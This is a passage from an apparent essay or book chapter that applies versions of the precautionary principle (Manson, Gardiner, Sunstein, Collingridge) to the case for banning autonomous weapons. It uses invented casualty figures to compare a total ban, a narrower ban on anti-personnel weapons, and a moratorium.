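Turner and Hartzell explain that the philosopher Neil Manson, trying to clear up confusion between versions of the precautionary principle in 2002, found that every version has three parts: a damage condition, which specifies the kind of harm; a knowledge condition, which sets how much evidence there must be that the activity would cause it; and a remedy, which says what to do about it. People can agree on the damage and still disagree about how much evidence to require or which remedy to choose.

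Autonomous weapons easily satisfy most damage conditions, since a mass killing or a war between nuclear powers would be serious and irreversible. The knowledge condition is harder to satisfy. The weapons satisfy it if the harm only has to be possible, and probably also if there has to be a plausible path to the harm, because armed groups already use drones and states already make small drones by the million. They would not satisfy it if it required direct evidence that armed groups can use them to kill on a mass scale.

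The 2015 signatories confidently predicted both an arms race and the spread of the weapons, so they did not rely on the claim that little evidence is enough to justify acting. Anyone who now argues for a ban on precautionary grounds makes a more modest argument, which is easier to defend but does not by itself justify a ban.

Turner and Hartzell divide precautions into four kinds. For autonomous weapons, abstinence would mean not building them. Prevention makes the harm less likely, as controls on detonators might. Mitigation reduces the damage, as a city could with nets and interceptors. Amelioration repairs the damage, for example by compensating victims. The precautionary principle does not favour any one of the four. They also see a tension between the knowledge condition and the remedy, because people who do not understand what causes a harm will struggle to know which precaution works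 best. For autonomous weapons, the best precaution depends on whether armed groups would get them from state factories or from hobby shops.

### Gardiner's rule for the worst case

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more exact rule based on maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. Maximin requires no probabilities, but it can lead to silly choices. Suppose one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on luck, and another is worth 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin takes the first, because 6 is better than 5, and gives up the chance of 15.

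Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, and the right-hand column below applies them to autonomous weapons.

| Gardiner's condition | Whether it holds for a ban |
|---|---|
| Nobody can reliably estimate how likely the outcomes are | Yes |
| Decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees | Not in a country under attack; perhaps in a safe one |
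| The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes | Yes, but a failed ban could have them too |
| The outcomes are realistic | Probably, for a well-funded group with a state sponsor |

Ukraine does not meet the second condition, because a drone that works under jamming can determine whether its troops keep a position. A safe country with many other weapons might give up autonomous ones more easily. The condition is also easier to meet if the ban covers only weapons that target people.

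The third condition is a bigger problem. Gardiner's everyday example of his rule is buying insurance. A person with a good policy knows that the insurer will pay if the house burns down, so the worst case is acceptable. But a ban does not guarantee an acceptable minimum, because the catastrophe might happen anyway. Using the invented numbers from before:

| What would happen | Deaths with a ban | Deaths without a ban |
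|---|---|---|
| The ban prevents the catastrophe | 500 | 100,000 |
| There is no catastrophe either way | 500 | 0 |
| The catastrophe happens either way | 100,500 | 100,000 |

The worst case is 100,500 deaths with a ban and 100,000 without one, so plain maximin counts against the ban. In a similar example from Hansson, adding a chemical to a dying lake might save the lake but would harm animals that drank from it. The worst case is that the chemical harms the animals and the lake dies anyway, so maximin favors leaving the lake untreated, which Hansson accepts as the cautious choice.

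The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer a rule called minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available in the same circumstances. The largest possible regret is 500 deaths with the ban and 99,500 without it, so a government following this rule would choose the ban.

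But this also changes if we add a case in which the ban invites an attack that would not otherwise have happened, so that 100,500 people die with the ban and nobody dies without it. The largest possible regret about the ban is then 100,500 deaths, slightly more than the 99,500 for having no ban. Both rules give the worst imaginable case as much weight as a likely one, so the decision depends on which cases people include.

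*There is no core to precaution (2009)* challenges Gardiner more generally, arguing that several practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than his single rule, and that it makes little sense to rank them from weak to strong. For example, a sailor near an unfamiliar coast might slow down or stay in deeper water, depending on the danger. This suggests that governments could do better by taking several modest measures than by looking for one rule that settles whether to ban the weapons.

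### Sunstein's version for catastrophes

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of stronger versions of the precautionary principle, defends a version for catastrophes and gives three reasons for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay without good reason when the burdens of acting are immediate and the benefits come much later. Governments also need to distinguish between risk and uncertainty.

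His point about delay applies well to autonomous weapons. A minister who gives up a drone programme upsets generals and manufacturers this year, while the people a ban might save don't know who they are. The distinction between risk and uncertainty also applies, because nobody has good estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

It is less clear that people underestimate this particular catastrophe. A frightening film such as *Slaughterbots* can make an event seem more likely than it is. Government officials who deal every day with enemies they can already see may instead underestimate the risk.

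Sunstein's reasons support taking precautions against a catastrophe, but they do not show that a ban is the right precaution. A government that accepted all of his reasons might instead buy interceptors to protect its cities. The reasons are most useful against the view that no one should act until the danger is proven.

### Precaution against the ban itself

Manson mainly criticized what he called the catastrophe principle, which demands precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. He objected that any precaution could also cause a catastrophe of its own. His objection resembles a reply to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in the Christian God because the mere possibility of hell outweighs anything they might give up. Critics answered that there might instead be a God who punishes people for believing out of self-interest.

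A country could give up autonomous weapons while its rival keeps them, and the rival could then attack. Simpson compares the case for a ban with the case against war. He writes that war is bad for humanity, but that this does not make it wrong for a particular country to prepare for one, since nobody has yet found a way to make everyone stop. Ukraine's history illustrates the risk of disarming. It gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its security, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of those weapons, so it is uncertain whether keeping them would have deterred Russia.

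Advocates can reply that a treaty could protect its members by taking effect only after all the major powers have joined. That would remove most of the danger of a negative r, but it would also let any one of those powers block the treaty. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries and has never come into force.

A better reply is to change what the treaty bans. Under a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, a country could still send autonomous drones against an invader's vehicles and piloted drones against its soldiers. Its defence would be somewhat weaker, but probably not enough to tempt a rival into starting a war. The objection is therefore much stronger against a total ban than against this narrower one.

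### Remote disasters and alarming stories

If a small chance of a terrible outcome justifies a ban, the same argument could justify banning almost anything. Ganascia and colleagues raised this objection to the open letter in a 2018 response, citing Wallach and Allen, who wrote that the difficulty with precaution is knowing when to invoke it. Wallach and Allen did not think the worries that critics and futurists had raised were grounds for stopping research.

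According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to accept that a threat has to be a realistic possibility. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging plausibility by factors such as precedents, analogies and fit with existing scientific knowledge. By that standard, a swarm attack by an armed group with a sponsor is far more plausible than the robot takeovers that worried people in the 1950s. Its ingredients all exist, although nobody has combined them on a large scale. A weapons treaty would also leave nearly all AI research alone, so the comparison with giving up computers is weak.

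Even so, a story made of plausible steps can be improbable as a whole. Suppose a swarm attack requires that someone mass-produces the weapons, a group wants to use them, the group can get thousands, it can store and launch them, and defences fail. If each step had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3%. This is above the 2% at which the invented ban broke even with r at 0.25, but well below the 10% it needed with r at 0.05. So even if the threat is this speculative, whether the ban is justified again depends on how effective it would be.

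Critics also suspect that campaigners exaggerate. Ganascia and colleagues thought that people chose the phrase "killer robot" for its emotional effect, since it suggests a machine that intends to kill, and nobody talks about a "killer missile". Campaign groups raise money and get attention by warning of disasters, and scientists can enjoy being prophets.

The manufacturers and officers on the other side have interests too. That someone benefits from a claim is a good reason to check it, but not to assume it is false. Who benefits matters most when outsiders cannot check the claim, as with a secret intelligence report or a company's own success rate.

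Some evidence suggests that governments more often act too late than too early. The philosopher Daniel Steel compared cases in which governments ignored early warnings with alleged cases of excessive precaution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that delay frequently led to serious and lasting harm. Many of the supposed overreactions had led to no regulation, and the rest mostly did little damage and were fairly easy to undo. One of these was a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin.

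Steel's cases concern health and the environment, and security policy may work differently. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States was actually ahead, but the false alarm encouraged it to build more. Governments may act faster on warnings about an enemy than on warnings about pollution, so a frightening film about drone swarms could persuade some of them to buy swarms.

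The philosopher Hans Jonas wanted people to give more weight to gloomy forecasts than to hopeful ones. Critics reply that someone who always discounts good news will end up with false beliefs. A sensible compromise is to have researchers estimate the danger of autonomous weapons as honestly as they can, and to let governments act on less evidence than a scientist would need to call the danger proven.

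### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge described a problem that affects nearly every new technology. At first the technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its harms to say what they should change. By the time they know, it has become part of how people live and work, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, a city could easily have planned differently for cars, but few people foresaw traffic jams and smog.

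In 2015, governments could have given up autonomous weapons easily, but nobody could reliably predict when the weapons would arrive, and hardly anyone outside the armed forces was discussing how much jamming would push armies towards autonomy. Governments know much more now, but armies at war are already using the weapons and would find them harder to give up.

Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could correct later and technologies that would stay easy to control, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed, similarly, that it can be worth paying to avoid an irreversible step if there is a good chance of learning more before having to decide. They called the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value. The usual example is a rainforest, which a government can still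 cut down next year if it waits but cannot put back once it is gone.

The spread of a cheap weapon is close to irreversible, because nobody can collect millions of drones from the black market. A ban is easier to reverse, because a country that left the treaty would still have factories for piloted drones and commercial software for recognising objects, and could resume making the weapons fairly quickly. A country that cheated could start just as quickly. A ban could also do permanent damage if a country lost a war because of it.

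### A moratorium or a treaty

Another invented example shows when a moratorium is a good way to keep options open. Suppose there is an even chance that the danger is real, with p at 6%, or that there is no danger. Governments will find out which in five years, and any catastrophe would come after that. A permanent ban would cause 100 extra deaths in the first five years and 400 later. It would remove a quarter of the danger if governments acted now, but only a twentieth if they let the weapons spread first. As before, the catastrophe would kill 100,000 people.

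| Policy | Expected lives saved, minus the cost |
|---|---|
| Permanent ban now | 250 |
| Five-year moratorium, then a ban if the danger is real | 450 |
| No restraint for five years, then a ban if it is still worthwhile | 0 |

The permanent ban saves 750 lives on average but loses 500. The moratorium does better by 200 lives, because there is an even chance that governments can drop it and avoid losing 400 lives later. Waiting without any restraint saves nobody, because by the time governments knew the danger was real, a ban would save only 300 lives and lose 400.

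This result depends on the moratorium holding. If some countries used the five years to prepare in secret, a later ban might remove only 15% of the danger instead of 25%. The moratorium would then be worth 150 lives, less than the permanent ban. Something similar happened after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history the next month. Still, the failed pause did not prevent a lasting agreement. In 1963 the three countries agreed to a treaty that banned all tests except those underground.

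A moratorium also keeps options open only if governments use the time to learn. During a pause, engineers could test on a range how often software mistakes a tractor for a tank, and intelligence agencies could watch what armed groups buy. But researchers would learn less about how the weapons behave in battle, unless countries outside the moratorium kept using them. *Future arms technologies and international law* argues for "preventive security governance" to reduce uncertainty, on the grounds that more cooperation and openness about new weapons would make the world safer. A moratorium that required its members to share test results would be more useful than one that only stopped them from buying weapons.

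Treaties can be flexible too, so a moratorium differs from them less than it seems. Most treaties let members leave after giving notice, as five countries recently did with the landmine treaty. A treaty can also expire after a set time or require its members to review its terms. The main difference is that a moratorium usually ends unless governments renew it, whereas a permanent treaty continues to bind them unless they leave.

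Restraint on autonomous weapons that target people should probably continue by default, because their spread would be hard to reverse and armies would lose less by going without them. A temporary limit makes more sense for weapons that target tanks or ships, because their military value is high and governments are still learning how dangerous they are. A treaty could permanently ban the first type and set rules for the second that expire after, say, ten years.

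### What "early" means once the weapons are in use

Human Rights Watch (2016) answered 16 objections to a ban in defense of a "preemptive prohibition" on fully autonomous weapons as a whole. A ban can no longer be preemptive for all of them, because Russia's V2U, which has probably been choosing its own targets since 2025, is already in service.

A ban can still be early for some weapons and some harms:

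| Weapon or harm | Whether a ban would still be early |
|---|---|
| Autonomous drones that attack vehicles and equipment | No, at least one army is using them |
| Autonomous drones that target people | Probably; Ukraine's reported 2024 test is the main exception |
| Autonomous weapons in the hands of armed groups | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| A war that autonomous weapons start or widen | Yes |

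Acting early helps mainly by keeping C low, as it did with blinding lasers, and r high, since fewer countries are selling the weapon. But there is no single date after which a ban becomes worthless. The landmine treaty came decades after landmines were in wide use, and it has still mostly held.

Some of the rules now under discussion do not have to be adopted early. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer) describes a common expectation that a new treaty would require countries to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, rather than ban a category of weapon. Such a rule could apply to drones that armies already own, because it concerns how soldiers use them, though jamming would tempt soldiers to break it.

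Premise 7 therefore holds in a modest form. Uncertainty alone is not a good reason to wait, but the premise does not justify every ban. With r at 0.05, the total ban in the invented example broke even at a 10% chance of catastrophe. If a ban on weapons that target people meant 50 lives lost, a tenth as many as the total ban, and was equally effective, it would break even at a 1% chance.
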